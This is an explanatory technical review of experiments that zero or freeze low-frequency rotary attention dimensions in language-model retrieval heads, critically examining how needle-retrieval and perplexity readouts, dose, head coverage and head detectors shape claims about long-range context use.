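# Choosing long-range and local tasks to measure the effect of perturbing attention dimensions

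## What is perturbed, what is measured, and why are two tasks compared?

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, whether they are one token or many thousands apart. Each layer has multiple attention heads that work in parallel (LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads). Each head compares tokens using vectors, often 128 numbers long, and an attention dimension is one coordinate of these vectors.

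Since 2024, several groups have investigated whether models use some attention dimensions for distant text and others for nearby text. Researchers usually perturb chosen dimensions while the model runs, then test it on one task that seems to need distant text and another that seems to need only the last few words. If performance drops only on the first task, they call the dimensions long-range. Whether the evidence supports that label depends at least as much on the two tasks as on the dimensions.

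### From queries and keys to an attention score

For each token, a head multiplies the model's current representation of that token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The score between the token at position $i$ and an earlier token at position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, scaled by the square root of the number of dimensions $d$. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WavePrune*, give the standard form:

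$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} q_{i,c}\,k_{j,c}$$

The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, using these weights.

The score is a sum with one term per dimension, so a researcher can delete or alter a few terms in a head without changing the others. However, the effect on the attention weights is far from proportional. In an invented example, a head gives the one relevant token a score of 10 and each of 4,000 irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The relevant token receives $e^{10}/(e^{10}+4000)$, or about 85% of the attention. If a perturbation lowers its score by 3 and changes nothing else, its share drops to about 22%.

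### Rotation and wavelength

Nothing in that formula depends on where the two tokens stand. Most current models add this information with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which groups the dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every rotary pair has its own fixed rate. When the head takes the dot product, the absolute positions cancel and only the distance $r=i-j$ remains. The score becomes a sum over 64 rotary pairs instead of 128 dimensions:

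$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{p=0}^{d/2-1} A_p\cos(\omega_p r-\varphi_p),\qquad \omega_p=b^{-2p/d}$$

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) equivalently writes each term as a cosine plus a sine. The amplitude $A_p$ is the length of the query's coordinate pair times the length of the key's, and $\varphi_p$ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. Both depend on content, meaning the tokens and their context, while distance enters only through $\omega_p r$. The constant $b$ is the RoPE base. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) gives 10,000 as the default and 500,000 as the larger value in Llama 3.

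The wavelength of a pair is the number of tokens over which it completes one full turn, $\lambda_p=2\pi/\omega_p=2\pi b^{2p/d}$. For a head with 128 dimensions the formula gives these values:

| Rotary pair | Wavelength at base 10,000 (tokens) | Wavelength at base 500,000 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 63 (slowest) | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

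Raising the base slows the rotation of every pair except the fastest, and it slows the slowest pair most. The fastest pair turns by 57 degrees at every token, so moving a distant fact by three tokens nearly reverses that pair's contribution. At base 10,000, the slowest pair turns by only 27 degrees over a text of 4,096 tokens.

This contrast suggests that the slow pairs may have a special role in long-range lookup. When a head must find a fact at an unpredictable distance, a fast pair could be at any angle, so it will not always contribute positively to the score. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) base their hypothesis on this argument in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, and *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the same reasoning to select a small low-frequency subspace for retrieval. Researchers disagree about what information the slow pairs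 carry. Barbero and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 7B uses its fastest pairs to build heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token, and they suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning. Wu and colleagues object that a slow pair still changes the score with distance, only more gradually, so low sensitivity to position does not prove that the information is non-positional.

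Papers also name the same dimensions differently. Chiang and Yogatama call the slow pairs the "last" dimensions, while Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, call them the "higher" ones. The order in which software stores the dimensions can add to the confusion. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, notes that dimension $j$ is paired with dimension $j+64$ in all four of the study's main models. Zeroing the last 16 dimensions in storage order would therefore remove one coordinate from each of the 16 slowest pairs, whereas zeroing the last 16 in frequency order would remove both coordinates of the eight slowest. The names low-frequency and high-frequency avoid this confusion.

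### Zeroing, mean replacement and freezing

Zeroing sets the chosen coordinates to 0. Since each term is a product, zeroing them in either the query or the key removes the whole term $A_p\cos(\omega_p r-\varphi_p)$, along with everything the pair contributed, both the match in content and the dependence on distance.

Freezing the rotation keeps the pair's learned coordinates but doesn't rotate them. The term becomes $A_p\cos\varphi_p$, which still depends on content but is the same at every distance. In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) computed, for each rotary pair, how much a head's attention weights change when they remove the pair's contribution, and how much the weights change when they only undo its rotation.

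An invented example shows how zeroing and freezing differ. At base 10,000, with amplitude 4 and $\varphi=0$, pair 48 contributes 4.0 (before scaling) at a distance of 10 tokens, 2.2 at 1,000 tokens, and −4.0 at 3,000 tokens. Zeroing changes all three contributions to 0, and freezing changes them all to 4. Zeroing therefore lowers the nearby token's score more than the score of the token 1,000 tokens away, and it raises the farthest token's score. Freezing leaves the nearby token's score unchanged. The arithmetic alone does not make zeroing a slow pair selective for distant text. If zeroing harms distant lookups in particular, the reason must lie in how the model uses the pair or in what the distant task requires.

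Zeroing and freezing can also give different results for the slowest pairs. These pairs rotate very little over the length of the text, so freezing them changes little. Shi and colleagues found that freezing at the slow end generally had weak effects, even in heads that depended on those pairs' contributions. Bayram interprets the damage from zeroing low-frequency dimensions as a loss of long-range position, but the head may instead have lost the content it used to recognise the right token, and zeroing alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

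Mean replacement replaces each actual value with an average taken over many tokens. Researchers choose it because an average is a more ordinary input for the rest of the model than a zero. The term is ambiguous, because what mean replacement removes depends on where researchers apply it. If they average the query and key coordinates before rotation, the pair still contributes a cosine of distance to the score, but the cosine is the same for all tokens, so the pair keeps information about position and loses information about content. If they average the keys after rotation, every key adds the same amount to its score for a given query. Softmax ignores a constant added to all scores, so the attention weights are the same as under zeroing. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) reports similar effects from mean, zero and minimum replacement,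 but it tested coordinates selected for their unusually large values, so the result may not hold for dimensions selected by frequency.

Each of these perturbations has a dose and a head coverage. The dose is the number of dimensions perturbed per head or the strength of the change, and the head coverage is the share of the relevant heads that are perturbed.

### Four readouts

A readout is the task and score by which researchers measure the effect. In needle retrieval they plant a short fact, the needle, in a long and irrelevant text, the haystack, and ask the model to repeat it. Passkey retrieval is the variant in which the fact is an arbitrary number or code. A prompt in Bayram's format looks like this, with an invented code:

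> [about 1,000 tokens from a public-domain book] The secret passphrase is 7KQ2M. [about 3,000 more tokens from the book] What is the secret passphrase?

The model scores 1 if its answer contains the exact code and 0 otherwise. The code is random, so the model cannot have learned it in training and has to take it from the context. The lookup distance is the number of tokens between the needed information and where it is used. Here it is about 3,000, and the experimenter can vary it by moving the needle.

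Multi-hop recall requires the model to chain two or more planted facts. For example, the text might contain "Mira has locker 40" and, thousands of tokens away, "Locker 40 opens with 7KQ2M." The model is then asked which code opens Mira's locker. Neither sentence is enough on its own, so the model must find Mira's locker number and use it to find the code.

Perplexity needs no planted fact. The model reads ordinary text, and the researcher records the probability $p_t$ that it gave to each token that actually came next:

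$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often use perplexity as the local or general task, assuming that a few preceding words are enough to predict most tokens. They also use short questions that fit into a few lines.

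### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used needle tests to identify retrieval heads, a small group of attention heads that attend to the needed information in the earlier text and help copy it into the answer. They count a head as copying a token when, as the model writes out the needle, the input token to which the head gives its highest weight is inside the needle and matches the token the model is producing. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that the head copies, so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over roughly 600 tests per model, with 20 text lengths and 10 needle positions, and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed it.

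Other studies use other detectors. Bayram checks, in a single pass, whether a head's highest weight falls on the needle when the answer begins. Chiang and Yogatama add up the attention from the question and answer to the instructions and documents, and keep the heads whose total is above 0.5. The choice of detector affects which heads are found. When Bayram compared the single-pass detector with a stricter copy-based score, the two sets of heads overlapped by 47% in OLMo-2 but only 22% in Qwen2.5. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) adds that a strict copy-based score can miss heads that find relevant text by its meaning, for instance when the answer is a paraphrase.

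The detector matters because researchers often perturb dimensions only inside the heads it returns. Selecting heads with needle prompts also biases the comparison between tasks, because the experimenter perturbs heads chosen because they copy needles and then finds that needle retrieval suffers most. That may be true of those heads, but a fair comparison would also perturb the heads on which the local task depends most.

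### What a second task adds

If perturbing some dimensions makes needle retrieval collapse, that alone shows little more than that the model needed something in the perturbed heads. The model might have lost its ability to find distant text, follow the question, or produce coherent output at all. A large enough perturbation harms almost any ability, and in Bayram's control runs, zeroing enough randomly chosen dimensions also destroyed recall.

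The second task serves to rule out general damage. When a perturbation harms one readout but spares another, the result is called a dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. For example, Shi and colleagues froze two rotary pairs in a small model with a training length of 2,048 tokens. The mean score on a set of retrieval tasks fell from 27.72% to 21.57%, while accuracy on short commonsense questions barely changed, from 42.66% to 42.63%, so the model could evidently still read and answer. Researchers usually infer from such a difference that the function of the perturbed dimensions is to support long-range use of context.

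A single dissociation does not justify that step. The result shows only that, at this dose, the perturbation lowered one score and not the other. The two tasks may rely on different dimensions, or they may rely on the same ones but the retrieval task tolerates less disruption, so that any moderate perturbation would lower its score first.

A double dissociation can rule out the simple explanation that needle retrieval is just the more fragile task. It requires another perturbation with the reverse pattern, such as one of high-frequency dimensions that raises perplexity on ordinary text but leaves needle retrieval intact. If the tasks differed only in fragility, any perturbation that harmed prediction of ordinary text would also harm needle retrieval. The reverse pattern therefore shows that the tasks differ in kind in at least one requirement. It does not show that this difference concerns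 distance, or that the model contains two separate mechanisms, and neuropsychologists have long argued about how much even a double dissociation can prove.

Bayram uses the term "double dissociation" more loosely, for the finding that silencing 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 abolishes needle retrieval while silencing 87 random heads has no effect. This compares two perturbations on one task, so it is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, but it doesn't show whether silencing the retrieval heads would have spared a second task. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) is closer to the classical design. It gave heads access to some frequencies and withheld others, on tasks built to depend either on position or on the identity of symbols. However, this contrast between position and content doesn't separate long-range from local tasks, because a symbol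 can be near or far.

Even a clean pattern across two tasks is hard to interpret, for three reasons. The most basic is that the tasks differ in more than distance. A needle prompt requires the model to reproduce an arbitrary string that appears once in the text, so the model must look it up. In ordinary text, the model can often predict tokens from grammar or general knowledge without looking anything up. A perturbation that impaired lookup at every distance would therefore hurt the needle task more, just as one that impaired only distant lookup would.

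The two scores also use different scales. Exact-match accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and can stay at its maximum while the underlying attention deteriorates, then fall steeply. Perplexity averages over thousands of tokens and has no upper limit. There is no way to convert between the two, so we can't assume that a ten-point loss of accuracy is a larger effect than a one percent rise in perplexity.

Finally, lengthening the context usually increases the lookup distance, but it also adds irrelevant tokens that compete for attention, and it may take the model past the lengths it was trained on. The invented head from the beginning shows how large the effect of competition alone can be. Among 4,000 irrelevant tokens, the loss of 3 points cut the relevant token's share of attention from 85% to 22%. Among 40 irrelevant tokens, the same loss cuts it from 99.8% to 96.5%, which might not change the model's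 answer. A researcher who compared the two would see far more damage to the long task than to the short one, although the perturbation lowered the score by 3 points in both and the calculation didn't involve lookup distance.

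## What happens to needle retrieval when low-frequency dimensions are zeroed?

In a June 2026 study, Bayram set the low-frequency dimensions of the retrieval heads to zero in five models. Needle recall fell in all five, in some of them to almost nothing. In the two models where Bayram also measured perplexity, the prediction of ordinary text suffered much less. This is the clearest published example of such a difference between retrieval and ordinary text prediction, and the study gives enough detail to work out how far the result depends on the dose, the choice of heads and the scoring. The experiment extends an earlier one in which Chiang and Yogatama masked the same class of dimensions and accuracy fell on questions about long documents.

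### Sixteen dimensions in thirty heads

The main model is OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Bayram ran it with weights rounded to 8 bits to fit it on a 24 GB graphics card, whose memory also limited the context to 4,096 tokens. The prompts have the passphrase format shown earlier, with a five-character code in the middle of the book text, so the lookup distance is always about 2,000 tokens. Recall is the share of 200 such prompts that the model answers with the exact code. Without perturbation, OLMo-2 gets all 200 right.

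Bayram ranked the heads with the single-pass detector and took the top 30, about 36% of the roughly 84 heads that passed the threshold. The perturbation zeroed 16 of the 128 dimensions in all 30 heads at once. For the low-frequency condition, that means the eight slowest rotary pairs. It is a small change, affecting less than 0.4% of the attention dimensions in the whole model. The other conditions zeroed the same number of dimensions per head, chosen differently, and used the same prompts:

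| Dimensions zeroed | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Lowest-frequency | 0.885 |
| Highest-frequency | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 |
| Highest-norm | 1.00 |
| Lowest-norm | 0.985 |
| Lowest-frequency, but in non-retrieval heads of the same layers | 1.00 |

Zeroing a head's highest-norm dimensions had no effect on recall. The norm of a dimension is the total size of the learned weights that produce it in the query. Chiang and Yogatama found that norms tend to increase towards the low-frequency end, so this result suggests that the slow pairs don't matter merely because their norms are large. The last row of the table shows that the same dimensions can be removed from 30 other heads in the same layers without reducing recall.

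After low-frequency zeroing the model failed on 23 of the 200 prompts. To rule out chance, Bayram used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. It ignores every prompt on which two conditions agree and checks whether the disagreements lean one way. The low-frequency and high-frequency conditions disagreed on 23 prompts, and each time the low-frequency condition was the one that failed. If every disagreement were a coin toss, the probability that all 23 fell on the same side would be

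$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{23}\approx 2.4\times10^{-7},$$

which is the p-value in the paper. Two repeats with other random seeds gave drops of 0.14 and 0.09, so the effect is clearly not sampling noise. The test can't help with the cause, though. The p-value would be equally small whether the lost dimensions carried information about position or about content.

### The effect of a larger dose

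Bayram then varied the number of zeroed dimensions in the same 30 heads, using one seed and a random control for each number. The last column is the difference between the two recall scores.

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Recall, random | Recall, lowest-frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.885 | 0.115 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.175 | 0.805 |
| 48 | 0.87 | 0.115 | 0.755 |
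| 64 | 0.375 | 0.070 | 0.305 |

Recall falls by 10 points when the number of zeroed low-frequency dimensions rises from 8 to 16, and by another 71 points from 16 to 32. An experimenter who stopped at 8 would have seen three failures in 200 and might have concluded that the low-frequency pairs hardly matter, while one who tested only 64 would have found that zeroing random dimensions also greatly reduces recall. The contrast between low-frequency and random dimensions is therefore strongest over a limited range. The paper's abstract reports recall at 32 dimensions, where the gap is widest, as 0.18 with low-frequency dimensions zeroed and 0.98 with random ones zeroed. Bayram writes that the gap widens as more dimensions are zeroed, but the table shows this only up to 32.

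The random control also becomes harder to interpret when many dimensions are zeroed. A random draw of 64 from all 128 dimensions includes, on average, 16 of the 32 slowest, so some of the damage in the random column may come from losing low-frequency dimensions. A high-frequency control would avoid this overlap up to 64 dimensions, half the head, but Bayram reports one for OLMo-2 only at 16.

Bayram takes the curve as evidence that the heads store what they need redundantly across a band of slow pairs, so that no single dimension is critical. That may be right, but the same curve would appear if each zeroed pair removed a similar part of the needle's lead over the surrounding text. Recall would stay near its maximum until the lead became too small, then collapse. The scoring would make the drop steeper, because an answer with one wrong character counts the same as no answer.

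### The perplexity control and the specificity ratio

To find out whether the perturbation had damaged the model in general, Bayram zeroed the same 16 low-frequency dimensions while OLMo-2 read eight plain passages of 4,096 tokens with no needle in them. Perplexity rose from 2.17 to 2.19, or 0.9%. Bayram combined this with the drop in recall in a specificity ratio:

$$\frac{\text{percentage rise in perplexity}}{\text{percentage drop in recall}}=\frac{0.9}{11.5}\approx 0.08$$

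A ratio below 0.33 counts as retrieval-specific. Bayram chose this cutoff before seeing the perplexity results, so they could not have influenced it. Bayram describes it as a personal convention with no basis in earlier literature and invites readers to apply their own.

The ratio is hard to interpret because it divides changes on two scales that have no common unit, and even switching between related measures changes the result. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss per token, rose by about 1.2%, and using it would put the ratio at 0.10. Replacing recall with the error rate would make the ratio undefined, because the error rate rose from zero and has no percentage increase.

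The cutoff also becomes more lenient as the damage grows. The limit on the perplexity rise was 0.5% at 8 dimensions, where recall dropped by 1.5%, and 3.8% at 16 dimensions. At 32 dimensions, the effect would still have counted as retrieval-specific if perplexity had risen by 27%, which would be serious damage to a language model.

This leniency already matters in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. With the same dose and number of heads, average recall over three seeds fell to 0.31, and perplexity rose by 8% to 13%. The ratio was between 0.12 and 0.18, so Qwen also passed. Despite this pass, Bayram calls the effect in Qwen only "retrieval-dominant" and reserves "retrieval-specific" for OLMo-2. According to Bayram, Chiang and Yogatama had also found that masking low-frequency dimensions harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that need no long context.

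Bayram reports perplexity only for the dose of 16 dimensions, so we don't know whether it stayed low at larger doses. The abstract places the collapse in recall to 0.18 at 32 dimensions next to the claim that the effect is task-specific, but the evidence for that claim comes from the 16-dimension dose, at which OLMo-2 still answered 88.5% of the prompts. The comparison with Qwen is a reason for caution, because recall fell about six times as far in Qwen as in OLMo-2 and perplexity rose about eleven times as much. If recall and perplexity also worsen together within one model, OLMo-2's perplexity at 32 dimensions would be well above 2.19. Measuring it would require only a few more runs.

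The perplexity control has two further limitations. Bayram gives no perplexity for high-frequency zeroing, so the result is a single dissociation, and needle retrieval may just be the more fragile task. Perplexity is also an average, so a rise of 0.9% can hide much worse predictions on the few tokens that depend on distant text. The starting perplexity of 2.17 is low for prose, which suggests that the passages were repetitive or that the model had seen them in training.

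### Null results caused by too small a perturbation

Bayram first zeroed 16 dimensions in each of the top 30 retrieval heads, one head at a time, and recall stayed at 1.00 every time. This doesn't show that the dimensions are unimportant, because OLMo-2 was at ceiling on the task and dozens of other heads can still find the code when one fails. The effect appeared only when 30 heads were perturbed at once.

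The same problem returned when Bayram again perturbed 30 heads, this time in other models. Thirty heads is about half of the retrieval heads detected in Qwen2.5-7B but less than a third of those detected in Qwen2.5-14B and in Mistral-7B. In the latter two models, Bayram perturbed increasing numbers of heads. The frequency effect in the table is recall after zeroing the slowest eighth of the dimensions minus recall after zeroing the fastest eighth in the same heads.

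| Model | Heads perturbed | Head coverage | Frequency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 of 101 | 30% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 of 101 | 50% | −0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 of 101 | 100% | −0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 97 | 31% | −0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 of 97 | 62% | −0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 97 | 100% | −0.69 |

With 200 prompts, an effect of −0.005 is a difference of one prompt. On that evidence, Mistral looked like a failed replication, and the paper's list of limitations still refers to a "null replication attempt on Mistral". But at full coverage, the same dose per head removed more than two thirds of Mistral's recall. Because the fast-pair condition perturbs the same number of dimensions in the same heads, perturbing more of the model can't by itself explain why the effect grows.

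Low head coverage can thus produce a false null even when the dose in each head is adequate. It can also distort comparisons between models. At 30 heads, the frequency effect was −0.115 in OLMo-2 and −0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B, but 30 heads is a larger share of Qwen's retrieval heads than of OLMo-2's. Bayram therefore compared five models at 50% coverage, including Google's Gemma-2-9B, whose heads have 256 dimensions and so received a dose of 32. The effects were −0.125 in OLMo-2, −0.14 in Mistral, −0.195 in Gemma, −0.585 in Qwen2.5-14B and −0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. The models still differed widely at matched coverage, and OLMo-2's effect barely changed between 36% and 50%. Bayram claims only that the effect has the same direction in all five models, which these numbers support, and not that any one model depends most on its slow pairs.

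Coverage also depends on how many heads the detector finds. Bayram counted between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in the finished OLMo-2, depending on the run. In a separate analysis of the model's training checkpoints, the count late in pretraining was between 300 and 449. A later stage of training or different detection settings might explain the difference. If the higher count were right, the original 30 heads would make up 10% or less of the retrieval heads.

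### How the head detector changed the control

At 50% coverage, Mistral's control failed badly. Recall was 14 points lower after zeroing the slow pairs in its retrieval heads than after zeroing the fast pairs, but zeroing the slow pairs in the supposedly non-retrieval control heads reduced recall to 0.00. The control heads evidently mattered more to the task than the retrieval heads.

Bayram suspected the detector because the single-pass version measures attention only when the answer begins. It can therefore include a head that attends to the needle without copying it, and miss one that copies only the later characters. A stricter version feeds the model the correct code one token at a time and checks whether each head attends to the token that has to come next, which is closer to the score Wu and colleagues used to define retrieval heads. Bayram repeated the perturbation with this copy-based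 detector on Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, and reran the single-pass version alongside it. The results below are all for 50% coverage at 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Detector | Frequency effect | Recall in the control (slow pairs zeroed in non-retrieval heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Single-pass, in the five-model comparison | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Single-pass, in the detector comparison | −0.205 | 0.585 |
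| Mistral-7B | Copy-based | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single-pass, in the five-model comparison | −0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single-pass, in the detector comparison | −0.925 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Copy-based | −1.00 | 0.94 |

With the copy-based detector, Mistral shows the clearest result in the study. Recall collapses completely when the slow pairs are removed from the retrieval heads and does not change when they are removed from the control heads. The most likely explanation is Bayram's, that the first detector had put some of the important heads in the wrong group. But Bayram switched to the copy-based detector after the control had failed, and applied it to only two of the five models, with one seed each. In Qwen, the control result was slightly worse with this detector than in the accompanying single-pass run.

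The table also shows that the paper reports different results for runs it describes the same way. Mistral's control recall is 0.00 in one run and 0.585 in another, and Qwen's frequency effect differs by 20 points. Bayram explains elsewhere that the detected heads change with the context lengths and threshold used for detection, which could produce gaps this large. If so, a single run at 50% coverage doesn't give a reliable estimate of either the frequency effect or the control recall.

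Bayram takes the Qwen rows as evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the detector, because recall collapsed with both sets of heads even though their overlap was only 0.14 (heads in both sets divided by heads in either). Two sets of 31 heads with that overlap would share about eight heads. Those eight may cause most of the collapse, in which case both detectors found the heads that matter. Alternatively, zeroing the slow pairs in almost any large group of attentive heads may disrupt the answer. Perturbing only the shared heads, and then only the others, would distinguish between these explanations.

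Another pair of Qwen results gives some support to the second explanation. When Bayram silenced all 58 detected heads, average recall fell to 0.58. Zeroing one eighth of the dimensions in just 30 heads lowered recall to 0.31. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first averages over contexts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens and the second uses only 4,096. But if the difference is real, a head without its slow pairs hurts recall more than a silenced head does, presumably because it still copies, but from the wrong places. In that case, interference from the perturbation causes part of the lost recall, and the drop in recall overstates how much the model normally depends on those dimensions.

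### The author's limits and the evidence since June 2026

Bayram acknowledges the study's limits. Bayram tested only needle retrieval, a synthetic task, because it isolates the copying operation that defines a retrieval head. Whether the same dimensions support realistic long-context work remains unknown. Only OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B have results from three seeds. All the perturbation experiments used 8-bit weights, and Bayram checked the effect of this rounding only for head detection and a comparison of norms on OLMo-2. One person wrote the code, ran the experiments and did the statistics, and nobody else reproduced the work before publication. The code is public, but no independent replication or published critique appears to exist as of early October 2026.

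Almost all the runs used 4,096 tokens, far below what some of these models support. In the one longer run, Qwen2.5-7B at 8,192 tokens, the frequency effect was −0.78, compared with −0.72 at 4,096 with the same heads and seed. This is too little evidence for Bayram's conclusion that the dependence on slow pairs "genuinely grows with context". Even with 200 prompts at each length, a difference of six points is only about one and a half standard errors, and Qwen's results at 4,096 tokens varied by more than that between seeds.

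The slow pairs hardly rotate at these lengths, which raises a more serious doubt about Bayram's reading that zeroing them removes long-range position. The argument for that reading is that these pairs have not yet completed a turn over the distance involved. OLMo-2 has a RoPE base of 500,000, which gives the eight slowest pairs wavelengths of about 609,000 tokens or more. Over the 2,000 tokens between the code and the question, the fastest of the eight turns by 1.2 degrees. When 32 dimensions are zeroed, which is where recall collapses, the fastest affected pair turns by 6 degrees. Pairs that turn so little give the head almost no information about distance, so zeroing them mostly removes the match in content. Freezing the rotation of the same pairs would test this directly. If content is what matters, recall should stay near 1.00.

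Shi and colleagues (September 2026) provide independent evidence in this direction, although their paper does not cite Bayram and is not a replication. Freezing pairs at the slow end had weak effects in several Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on book text of up to 32,768 tokens. Gemma-7B was an exception, with rotation mattering far into the slow end. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, which Bayram did not perturb, heads with a strong retrieval tendency depended mainly on the slow pairs, which agrees with Bayram's central result. In Shi and colleagues' own small model, the average retrieval score was 27.64% with two of the slowest pairs frozen and 27.72% with no change. Their main measure was the change in a head's attention weights rather than the correctness of an answer, so their work supports the claim about which pairs retrieval heads use but does not show how many needles a model would miss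 without them.

Two other papers from 2026 fit the broad pattern, though neither perturbs retrieval heads. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports on models trained for a synthetic retrieval task with target windows of 1 to 512 tokens. As the window widened, the pairs that contributed most to the attention score shifted from fast to slow. Du and colleagues removed each pair's contribution at distances beyond its own wavelength, so that only slow pairs could affect the attention scores of distant tokens. HELMET scores, which combine several long-context tests, rose in four of five models, including from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B. This agrees with Bayram's finding that retrieval heads can still find the needle without their fastest pairs, but the fifth model did not improve, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

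## What does perplexity measure, and what can it miss?

Researchers who use perplexity as a local measure, as Bayram did, assume that a model can predict most tokens from nearby text. Studies of how far back models use context largely support this assumption, but they also find a minority of tokens whose prediction depends on distant text.

### How far back prediction depends on context

An early study, *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018), tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers have since largely replaced. It shuffled, replaced or dropped earlier words and measured how much perplexity rose. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average, but the order of words beyond the nearest 50 hardly mattered, so the distant text supplied little more than a topic. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) found a similar result for transformers. According to the summary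 in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021), distant text usually helped, but mostly through its content words and local word order, and much less through the order of its sentences.

Sun, Krishna and colleagues tested two transformers that could read up to 8,000 tokens in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021). Text more than 2,000 tokens back improved the prediction of only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy from that text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) connects this finding with a theoretical result from Sharan and colleagues (2018) that if the past of a text carries limited information about its future, the average benefit of a longer context must be small. For example, suppose the first half of a chapter carries 40 nats of information about the next 4,000 tokens (a nat is the unit of loss when the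 logarithm is natural). Perfect use of that half would lower the expected total loss by 40 nats, an average of 0.01 per token, whether the benefit is spread across all 4,000 tokens or concentrated in ten.

More recent models show the same skew. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They kept only the tokens that a model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context. Then they gave the model the last 32 tokens, the last 96, and so on, until it again ranked the right token first by a clear margin. For 75% to 80% of the tokens tested, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

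That figure probably exaggerates how local prediction is. The selection leaves out every token the model got wrong, and a token counts as solved once it ranks first again, even if the missing text would have made it far more probable. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to resemble those from the full context, the model needed more text. Under the stricter of two thresholds, the skew toward short contexts was much weaker.

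Two other studies also find that distant text has a wider influence. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context of three long-context models improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. This count ignores the size of each improvement, and the prediction of some other tokens became worse. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) found that in many English texts the uncertainty about the next character keeps falling until the context reaches at least 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Claude Shannon, who first estimated this uncertainty, had put the plateau near 100 characters. Distant text therefore seems to improve the prediction of many tokens slightly, with large improvements for only a few.

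### What a rise from 2.17 to 2.19 can hide

The rise in OLMo-2's perplexity corresponds to an extra loss of

$$\ln\frac{2.19}{2.17}\approx 0.0092\ \text{nats per token}.$$

Bayram's three seeds gave rises of 0.9% to 1.0%, so rounding matters little here. If the perturbation harmed only a share $f$ of the tokens and left the others unchanged, each harmed token lost $0.0092/f$ nats on average, and its probability fell to about $e^{-0.0092/f}$ of its former value:

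| Share of tokens harmed | Extra loss per harmed token (nats) | New probability, relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0092 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.092 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.01% |

One percent of the tokens in Bayram's eight passages is about 330 tokens. If only those tokens depend on distant text, the rise in perplexity from 2.17 to 2.19 could mean that the model assigns them less than half the probability it did before.

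Even a complete failure to retrieve a needle would barely change such an average. Take a 4,096-token text that includes a question and a five-character answer, with one token per character. Suppose the model goes from near certainty about each character to guessing at random among 36 letters and digits. The total loss on those five tokens rises by $5\ln 36\approx 17.9$ nats, or 0.0044 nats per token when averaged over the whole text, which would raise a perplexity of 2.17 to 2.18. That increase is about half of what Bayram's perturbation caused on plain text.

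We can't tell from the arithmetic which tokens OLMo-2 became worse at predicting. Perplexity would rise by the same amount if every token lost 0.9% of its probability. If some tokens became easier to predict, the damage to others was larger than the table suggests. To find out, we would need each token's loss before and after the perturbation.

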